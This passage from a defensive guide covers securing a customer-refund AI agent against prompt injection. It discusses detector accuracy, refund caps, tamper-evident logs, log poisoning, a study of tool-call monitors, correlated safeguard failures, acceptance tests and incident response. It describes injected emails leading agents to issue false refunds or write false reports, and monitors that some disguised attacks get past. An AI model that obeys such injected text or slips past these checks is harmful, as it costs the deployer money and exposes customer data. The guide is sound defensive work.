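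The same detectors varied just as much in what they caught. When Liu set each one to flag 1% of harmless text, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in one benchmark and 2.1% in another. At its normal setting, PIGuard also gave "Password updated." its highest injection score. Liu attributes much of the variation to training data, because detectors worked best on text in the same form as their training data. He used fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapted to a detector would do better than these figures suggest.

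False-alarm rates were more consistent across the two agent benchmarks than detection rates. A detector that often flagged harmless tool results in one tended to do so in the other. The retailer can measure each candidate detector's false-alarm rate by running it over a few thousand of the retailer's own old emails and order records, after staff have checked a sample for attacks.

Other studies found high false-alarm rates when they tested detectors on harmless activity. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) describes a detector for false notes in an agent's memory. The detector's original test included no ordinary harmless sessions. When the researchers ran 4,160 such sessions, it flagged 41.2% of them. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal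 activity. In applications outside their training data, standard probes flagged 57% of harmless conversations that closely matched attacked ones. Adding harmless conversations of this kind to the training data reduced the figure to 22%.

All of these are laboratory results. Published measurements from live deployments in 2025 and 2026 are scarce. The closest are Anthropic's two rates, but most of the harmful cases they are based on weren't attacks. Deployers have reason to be sceptical of any vendor who quotes a detection rate without the number of false alerts per day at a named customer.

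Alerts based on exact conditions avoid much of the problem. The retailer can have the system alert staff when:

- the payment service reports a refund that has no matching record in the checking service;
- the agent's machine tries to contact a destination outside its five permitted ones;
- someone changes the policy, the agent's credentials or the logging settings outside a planned update.

These events should almost never happen in normal operation, so staff can investigate each one. A refused refund is a weaker sign, because an honest customer may well ask for $250 back on a $250 order.

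*Silent Egress* (2026) offers some support for alerts on unexpected connections. In 480 runs with malicious web pages, a small model contacted the attacker's address almost nine times in ten. In 120 runs with harmless pages, it never did. The paper concludes that outgoing requests are a very clear signal. However, the harmless runs counted only requests to the attacker's address, which the model had no reason to contact. A research agent visits unfamiliar sites all day, so most alerts about new sites would be false alarms. The alert works for the refund agent because that agent has only five legitimate destinations.

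### How much can happen before anyone reacts

A data leak can take only a single web request. By the time anyone reads an alert about that request, the attacker has the data, and the retailer can only learn from the alert that it may have a breach to report. Preventing the leak depends on the network rules.

Money is different because the retailer can limit how fast it leaves. Refunds of up to $100 mostly go through without review, about 240 on a normal day, and the retailer has capped them at $24,000 a day. Suppose it also allows no more than 30 of them in any 60 minutes, three times the average hourly number. If *T* is the time in hours from the first bad refund until someone stops the agent, the loss is at most the smaller of

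- $100 × 30 × (⌊T⌋ + 1), from the hourly limit, and
- $24,000 × (⌊T/24⌋ + 1), from the daily cap, applied to any 24 hours.

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. The added 1 accounts for the fact that an attacker can use a whole hour's allowance in the first minute.

| When staff stop the agent | Time | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the alert at once | 10 minutes | $3,000 |
| Someone reads it after a long meeting | 3.5 hours | $12,000 |
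| The next morning | 14 hours | $24,000 |
| On Monday, after an attack on Friday evening | 62 hours | $72,000 |

With the daily cap alone, the first row would also be $24,000, because nothing would prevent 240 refunds in ten minutes. The hourly limit makes a fast response worthwhile. Over a weekend the hourly limit no longer matters, and the retailer needs either someone on call or a lower cap when the office is closed.

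Actual losses would probably be far smaller. The refund rules allow refunds only on a customer's own orders, and never for more than the customer paid, so a single attacker would first have to buy a lot. The loss could approach these limits if someone published an email that worked and hundreds of customers copied it.

When refunds reach the hourly limit, the checking service can also automatically suspend all unreviewed refunds until a person has looked at them. This stops a sudden rush at $3,000, even on a Saturday night. It also delays refunds for honest customers on unusually busy days, and it doesn't catch an attacker who stays just below the limit, so the retailer still needs the daily cap.

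A delay before payment would help even more, because monitoring could then prevent a loss instead of only recording it. If the checking service paid each day's refunds together in the evening, an alert at three in the afternoon could still stop a refund the agent requested that morning. Customers would wait up to a day longer for their money.

### Proving who was responsible

Suppose the retailer accuses an employee of approving false refunds, and she replies that someone changed the log. An ordinary log can't settle the matter. *AUDITA* (2026) points out that standard agent telemetry has no signatures tying entries to whoever made them and no proof that the log is complete.

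A hash chain makes changes visible. Each record *rᵢ* gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous record's fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

H is a hash function, as in effect binding. If someone later changes the $150 in an old record to $15, that record's fingerprint and every later one will no longer match. But a person who controls the whole log could recalculate all the fingerprints, so the retailer should send the latest one each day to an outside party, such as its auditor or a separate storage account that the log's administrators can't alter.

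The chain can't reveal an action that never entered the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues that a company can support the claim "every external action is logged" only by comparing its log, in both directions, with an independent record in which every such action must appear. For refunds, the payment service's monthly statement is such a record. If the statement lists 9,001 refunds and the log lists 9,000, one payment bypassed the checking service. If the log has a refund that the statement lacks, either the payment failed or the log is wrong. For replies, the company can use the mail service's list of sent messages.

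The agent needs its own service account, because if it shares one with staff, nobody can tell its refunds from theirs. Reviewers need personal logins for the same reason. The retailer can then see from its records which account proposed the coat refund, which policy version allowed it and which reviewer approved it. It can't prove from them that the customer lied or wrote the email herself, so it would still need evidence from outside its own systems to recover the money from her.

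### Risks that the logs create

A complete log brings together data that the retailer otherwise keeps separate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that such a log may contain whole tasks, personal data and access tokens, which makes it a valuable target. Someone who can't get into the order database might find much of the same information in a poorly protected log.

Sensitive data can also enter a log by accident. Cowork's event stream includes users' email addresses and the names of connected folders even when an administrator has turned content off. Anthropic warns that an error message may repeat part of the request that caused it. The retailer should remove such data before storing the events. The payment key can't leak through the agent's logs, because only the checking service holds it.

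*Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests logging fingerprints of arguments and results instead of the raw values. This suits the customer's email, which the retailer can keep in its mail archive while logging only a reference and a fingerprint. That is enough to show later that nobody altered the text. Fingerprints work badly for refund amounts because there are only 20,000 possible amounts up to $200. Anyone could calculate all the fingerprints and find the match, and an investigator would have to do the same just to read the log. The amount and order number should stay readable, with access limited to the few people who need them.

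The archive then has to keep each email for as long as the log refers to it. If the mail system deletes messages after 30 days and a bank disputes a refund after 60, the retailer will have only the fingerprint of an email it no longer has. Keeping every email indefinitely would create a problem under data protection law, so the compliance officer should set the same retention period for the log and the archive.

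Logs can also carry prompt injection. In February 2026, GitHub's *OpenClaw log poisoning (indirect prompt injection) via WebSocket headers* reported that OpenClaw had copied parts of incoming connection requests into its logs without cleaning them or limiting their length. Anyone who could reach the gateway could therefore put text into the logs without logging in. If the owner later asked a model to read the logs to help diagnose a fault, the model might treat that text as an instruction.

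OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13. *OpenClaw Flaw Enables AI Log Poisoning Risk* (Underhill, 2026) reports that its maintainers said the impact was limited for anyone who didn't feed logs to a model or other automation. Their security policy at the time still excluded prompt injection unconditionally, but they treated this case as a vulnerability, presumably because they could fix the code that wrote the logs.

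When a monitor produces more alerts than people can read, the retailer may want to feed the logs to a model. The attacker's email could then reach the model that assesses whether the attack needs attention. That model should receive the structured fields from the checking service without the customer's text, and it should have no tools. It may sort alerts for staff but shouldn't be able to close them. The refund agent doesn't need to read any logs.

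Staff should also check a model's account of an incident against the records. In *APTInvestBench*, AI systems investigated the same intrusions with full records and with records from the computers alone. Some actions could have been established from either set. Of those that the reports substantiated with full records, only 64.5% were still substantiated with the smaller set. The reports based on the smaller set covered some new actions instead, so overall coverage looked similar even though the two sets of reports supported different parts of what happened.

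## Testing the controls together and responding to an incident

The retailer will run its refund rules, network filter, reviewers and alerts together, and it can't tell from testing each one separately how much an attacker could still get past all of them. In November 2026, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar tested several kinds of control against the same attacks in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*.

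### Thirteen defences against the same attacks

The researchers built an environment with 13 tasks and 12 tools. In each task the agent reads something that contains injected text, and it can then send email, change files or adjust equipment settings. A separate program decided whether an attack had worked by checking for any action that the user's request didn't authorise. The 13 defences combine three kinds of control:

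- In-prompt defences are a warning in the agent's instructions, spotlighting (marking untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart), and a model that looks for injections.
- Monitors are ordinary code that checks tool calls. The simplest has only a list of permitted tools. Two others check argument values, one naively and one with protection against disguised values. The strictest, the task-bound monitor, permits only what the user's task requires and stops confidential data from leaving.
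- Human approval can work alone or with taint tracking, which marks data derived from untrusted input so that a reviewer sees the actions that follow from it.

Of 33 working attack variants, many of which disguised an argument value, the tool-list monitor would have let through 27, the monitor with naive checks 18, the one with hardened checks 6 and the task-bound monitor 1. These counts come from running the monitors' code, so they don't depend on assumptions about how models behave.

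### Results with two real models

The researchers then ran two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, through the tasks. Each combination of model and defence had 156 runs with an attack and 78 without. They did not test human approval or taint tracking with a real model.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded (1.5B / 7B) | Legitimate tasks completed (1.5B / 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 86% | 50% / 99% |
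| Warning in the instructions | 65% / 55% | 59% / 100% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 42% / 40% | 54% / 100% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 10% / 0% | 37% / 100% |
| Tool list | 42% / 67% | 78% / 99% |
| Naive argument checks | 10% / 21% | 73% / 100% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% / 22% | 68% / 95% |
| Task-bound monitor | 1.3% / 7.7% | 71% / 99% |
| Task-bound monitor, spotlighting and detector | 0% / 0% | 44% / 100% |

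With the task-bound monitor in place, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of runs, but the monitor stopped nearly all of these calls. The 14 attacks that succeeded all came from one task, where the agent had permission to write a status report and the injected text made it write a false one. No check on the tool or the recipient could have caught the false report. The false claim about the coat poses the same problem for the retailer.

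The monitor didn't make the agents less useful. The smaller model completed more legitimate tasks with it than without it, because the monitor blocked the unauthorised actions that the model often attempted even when there was no attack. Adding spotlighting and the detector stopped the remaining attacks but cut the smaller model's completion rate from 71% to 44%.

For the larger model, spotlighting and a detector did better than the task-bound monitor, and none of the 156 attacks against them succeeded. But all the attacks used fixed texts, and nobody tried to write one that the detector would miss. A test that repeats the same few attacks can make a weak control look strong. For example, the naive and hardened argument checks look equally good in the table, although the naive version admitted three times as many disguised variants.

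The monitor's results also need caution because its list of permitted actions was the same list that the judging program used to define an authorised action. Part of its success therefore follows from the design. A real deployer has to write that list and may leave something out.

### Results that depend on a simulated model

The rest of the study replaces the language model with a formula. It gives the chance that the model obeys an injection as

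P(obeys) = σ(a₀ + u + bs − δ),

where σ converts any number into a probability, a₀ is the model's general susceptibility, u depends on the task, s is the strength of the attack (multiplied by a constant b), and δ is the effect of the in-prompt defences. The researchers also assumed that these defences weaken as an attacker keeps trying. In the worst case, a fully compromised model obeys every time and tries every attack variant. The study scores harm by the tool used, from 3 for writing a file to 10 for leaking confidential data, and counts 8 or more as severe.

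| Defence, with a fully compromised model | Attacks that succeeded | Severe actions | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or any in-prompt defence | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Tool list, or naive argument checks | 92% | 62% | 7.08 |
| Hardened argument checks | 62% | 8% | 2.92 |
| Task-bound monitor | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Same, with approval of severe actions | 23% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Same, with approval triggered by taint as well | 9% | 0% | 0.26 |
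| Approval and taint tracking, no monitor | 100% | 100% | 10.00 |

Requiring approval for severe actions added nothing, because the monitor had already blocked them all. Reviewers helped only when taint tracking also sent them less dangerous actions that the monitor allowed, such as writing a report. Taint would be a poor trigger for the refund agent, because its sessions all begin with a stranger's email and so would be tainted from the start.

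The harm score may understate how serious the remaining attacks are. Writing a file rates 3, so a false report also rates only 3, even if it lists a dangerous pressure reading as normal. The researchers advise operators who consider such content more serious to send it for review at a lower threshold.

The formula did badly when the researchers checked it against real models. They gave the 1.5B model injections at six supposed levels of strength. It followed half of those at the third level but only 4% at the fourth, so the levels were different kinds of attack and not points on one scale. The larger model's results also contradict the assumption that persistence eventually defeats every in-prompt defence. With spotlighting and a detector, the estimated attack success rate after ten attempts was still zero, while the simulation had predicted 100%. Tests by Nasr and colleagues showed that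 real adaptive attackers have broken many detectors, but this study can't establish how quickly that would happen.

The monitor's limits hardly depend on the formula. When the researchers replaced the formula with the rates they had measured for the 1.5B model, the task-bound monitor still let through 7.7% of attacks after ten attempts and 23.1% with a compromised model.

### Approval budgets

Human review without a monitor failed because the simulated attacker could keep asking. The study gives the chance that a reviewer catches a harmful request as

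h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ,

where L is the average number of legitimate requests per task and k is the number of earlier attempts and requests. A fresh reviewer catches 90%. Even if that never declined, an attacker who made 22 requests would have a 90% chance of getting at least one approved, since 1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.9.

An approval budget limits how many requests may reach the reviewer during one task, and code refuses any beyond that number. Without a monitor, 97.8% of attacks still led to a severe action under a budget of eight, compared with 73.2% under a budget of four, 37.4% under two and 17.3% under one. A budget of one also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed from 99.5% to 95.4%. When added to the task-bound monitor, which already prevented every severe action, a budget of one reduced average harm from 0.24 to 0.04. All of these figures depend on the assumptions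 made about the reviewer.

The retailer already stops the agent from handling an order after a refusal. It should also limit each customer's daily requests, because an attacker with several orders could otherwise ask about each one. Requests over the limit go to ordinary customer service, where staff can reply and ask for evidence.

### Why miss rates don't multiply

If a detector misses 10% of attacks and a second model also misses 10%, it is tempting to conclude that only 1% get past both. That is correct only if the two fail independently. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the exact formula for two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂:

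P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The correlation ρ measures how strongly the two layers tend to miss the same attacks. If they fail independently, ρ is zero and the second term disappears.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often controls miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that should have been blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time, a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. Choosing judges from different vendors helped little. A set of fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Anthropic's tester study found a similar overlap between people and its classifier.

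The rules' advantage has limits. Yang did not test attackers who adapted to the defences, and the rules missed 52.9% of attacks on one set of cloud-computing tasks. If a layer misses half of all attacks, it still lets through about half of those its partner misses, even when the two fail independently. Adding more rules for those tasks reduced the rules' miss rate by a fifth, but adding them to a stack that already had three judges caught no additional attacks. Deployers therefore have to test the combination they plan to use.

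A small shared weakness can also cause most of the cases in which two controls fail together. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which discusses safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, distinguishes independent failures of two barriers from a common cause that defeats both at once. Suppose each barrier independently fails 1% of the time, so both fail in 1 of 10,000 cases. If a common cause also defeats both in 1 of 1,000 cases, the combined failure rate is about 11 times as high.

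The retailer's refund rules and approval cards can fail together because both take their facts from the order database. If someone attaches an order to the wrong customer, the rules will allow the refund and the reviewer's card will show the same wrong customer. Comparing the order with the payment service's own record of who paid might catch the error, but adding reviewers wouldn't.

### An estimate and a bound

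Suppose the $200 limit is the only control in place, so nobody reviews refunds. If 50 injected emails arrive in a day, the model obeys 20% of them, and each one it obeys produces a $200 refund, the expected loss is 50 × 0.2 × $200 = $2,000. If the model obeys all 50, the loss is $10,000.

| Added control | Expected loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Detector that catches 90% of injections | $200 | $10,000 |
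| Cap of $1,000 a day on refunds without review | Just under $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Both | About $200 | $1,000 |

The detector gives the lower expected loss, but that is an estimate based on earlier attacks. If an attacker finds a wording that the detector misses and the model always follows, all 50 emails succeed. The cap bounds the loss because once $1,000 has gone out, code holds the next refund regardless of the email's wording. This bound holds only if the code is correct and every refund goes through it. It also covers only money paid without review, and reviewers may wrongly approve some of the refunds the cap sends them.

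A cap this low would be expensive for the retailer because staff would have to review many more honest refunds. If these average $35, 28 of them would use up the cap, and the other 212 of the 240 that normally need no review would go to staff. At three minutes each, that is more than ten hours of work. The $24,000 cap avoids this but would not stop 50 emails, which could yield at most $5,000 without review because staff check any refund over $100. If the retailer's records show that few honest refunds go to new customers, the finance director could add a $1,000 cap for new customers only.

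The simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues also suggests that deployers shouldn't relax one control because they have another. With the hardened argument checks and working taint tracking, sending reviewers fewer actions made little difference to safety. When taint tracking failed, the same change raised the share of severe actions from 1.7% to 7.7%. The retailer should therefore keep the review threshold at $100 even if it buys a detector.

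### The acceptance test

The retailer uses an acceptance test to decide whether the agent may go into service. The test assumes that the attacker controls the model, so the retailer can, like Mellafe Zuvic, replace the model's output with prepared tool calls, using a script and the payment service's test mode. The result then doesn't depend on whether the model follows the attacker's instructions during the test.

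The script should send each forbidden call directly to the control under test. If the calls go through the whole system, the refund rules might block everything and hide a fault in the approval gate behind them.

| Control | What to replay | Pass | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | A call to a tool the agent shouldn't have | Refused and logged | The model gets an error, but staff get no record |
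| Refund rules | $201; another customer's order; an amount that isn't a number; two $150 refunds on one order at the same moment | No more than one $150 refund reaches the payment service | A second refund goes through because the total was out of date |
| Daily caps | Permitted refunds until the cap is full, then one more | The last one waits, even after a restart | The count starts again with a new session |
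| Network rules | A connection to an unlisted destination from every program on the machine; a listed one with someone else's key | All blocked | The filter stops the agent's tools but not a setup script |
| Approval gate | A changed amount after approval; the same approval twice; no answer | No payment | Silence counts as approval |
| Emergency stop | A stop while refunds are waiting | Nothing is paid afterwards | The queue keeps emptying |
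| Log | A search for every attempt above | Every attempt appears with its values | Refused calls are missing |

The tester should look for payments in the payment service's own records, since a faulty checking service might log a refusal and still pay. A control that runs fixed code fails the whole test if a single forbidden action goes through. The disguised variants that distinguished the naive monitor from the hardened one are a good source of further test cases.

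Detectors and reviewing models can't meet a standard of zero misses, so the finance director has to set an acceptable miss rate beforehand and decide how to count cases that a model passes to a person. One of Yang's judges had a miss rate of 1.4% if those cases counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. The stricter count is right wherever nobody is available to review those cases.

The test also needs legitimate requests, because an agent that refuses everything would pass all the checks above. The retailer can replay 300 honest refunds from its records, about one day's worth. If the rules wrongly refuse none of them, the true rate of wrong refusals is probably below 1% (at 95% confidence), or three customers a day. Staff should trace any wrong refusal to the rule that caused it and correct that rule. They should also run the same cases with the real model, which may refuse or misunderstand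 requests that the rules allow.

The retailer should repeat the whole test after every change to the model, a tool or the framework. An update can make a reviewing model worse. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of Yang's 560 dangerous actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Differences in how he collected the answers may explain part of the gap. A model can also change without notice. He requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of cases, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. In 36 of those, the only sign was the model name recorded with each call. The retailer should log that name and rerun the test when the name changes. A weekly run would catch changes to remote tools, which may not have version numbers.

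### An incident, in order

Suppose the payment service lists a $900 refund for the camera, but the checking service has no record of it. The refund must have bypassed the checking service, so staff have to assume that more could follow.

The person on call immediately suspends the agent's process, blocks its network access and freezes any pending refunds. Switching off refunds at the checking service alone wouldn't be enough, because this payment never went through it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends deciding beforehand who has the authority to disable a system. Whoever is on call at the retailer should be able to do it without asking a manager. For less serious cases, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests leaving the agent with read-only tools, so it could still look up orders while staff write the replies.

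Next, the lead engineer revokes the credentials at the services that issued them, because deleting a key from the agent's machine doesn't help if someone has already copied it. The credentials include the agent's service account and its keys for the mail service, the order database and the model provider. In this case they also include every key that can make refunds. Microsoft warns that standard procedures for security teams don't cover steps such as revoking an agent's own identity, so the retailer should list these credentials before an incident happens.

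Advice differs on when to copy the evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI calls for forensic copies before containment, while *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, begins by isolating the agent. When money is leaving, stopping the agent has to come first. Blocking the network and revoking keys destroy little evidence, but restarting or reinstalling the agent could destroy a lot, so the engineer should copy everything before anyone tries to repair the agent.

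The copies should include the raw email, the model's full input and output, and the log. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* adds the startup instructions, tool descriptions, plugins, stored memories and policy settings, with a fingerprint of each so that later changes can be detected. Keeping the model's output is particularly important because running the model again may not reproduce it.

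The investigator then looks for the text that caused the refund by tracing the payment back through the case number to the email. The investigator should read the raw message, because formatting can hide instructions like those that Eykholt and colleagues planted. If the email contains nothing unusual, the text may have come from a tool description, a saved note or a field the customer filled in when ordering. Once the investigator finds the text, staff should search for copies in other messages and keep the agent from reading the original or any copy again.

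A sample procedure from the Coalition for Secure AI begins by scanning for known injection templates and stops if there are none. The scan would miss an attack with new wording, and the investigation would end there. It is safer to start with the unexplained payment and continue until investigators find its cause.

The cause of an incident may not be an attack. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds each reported agent incident offline, alongside a copy that lacks only the suspected cause. The system reproduced the reported harm in 89% of 108 reconstructions. Most incidents with real-world harm had no attacker, and the agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task.

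The retailer can use the same method by running the case with and without the suspicious paragraph. It should run each version many times, because agents built on five current models repeated the reported mistake in only 18% to 33% of runs. At 18%, there is about a 1 in 7 chance that the mistake won't appear in ten runs, and about a 1 in 50 chance that it won't appear in 20.

Suppose the investigator finds that a framework update switched the original payment tool back on, and that the tool carried out the injected request using an old key that the retailer had never revoked. The retailer must then decide whether the attack crossed a boundary that the framework's maintainers had promised to enforce. It did if the retailer's setting still denied the tool and the framework ignored that setting. If the maintainers stated in the release notes that the update would reset the setting, the retailer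 should have checked it. Leaving the old key active was the retailer's mistake in either case.

The answer determines who can fix the problem.

| Finding | Report to |
|---|---|
| The framework ignored a restriction it promised to enforce | Its maintainers, privately, with the version, the setting and a way to reproduce the failure |
| The model obeyed the email, but no promised restriction failed | The retailer's own developer, who removes the permission; the model developer may want the example |
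| A tool's description contained the instructions | The tool provider |
| A refund followed the rules but rested on a false claim | The finance director, who may change the rules |
| Money left | The payment service, which may still be able to stop it |
| Personal data left | The data protection authority and, if the risk to them is high, the customers |

Reports about personal data can't wait until these steps are finished, because the EU's 72-hour reporting limit may already be running. Legal counsel should therefore hear about the incident on the first day. The framework's maintainers should also be told before the investigation is complete if other users could lose money in the same way.

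Before the agent returns to service, the engineer rebuilds it from a copy that predates the incident and issues new keys. The engineer also permanently adds the $900 call to the acceptance test, along with a check that the old payment tool stays off. If the agent passes, it can first draft replies, then propose refunds that staff approve one by one. The retailer should let it pay without review again only after comparing several days of payments with the log and finding no differences.
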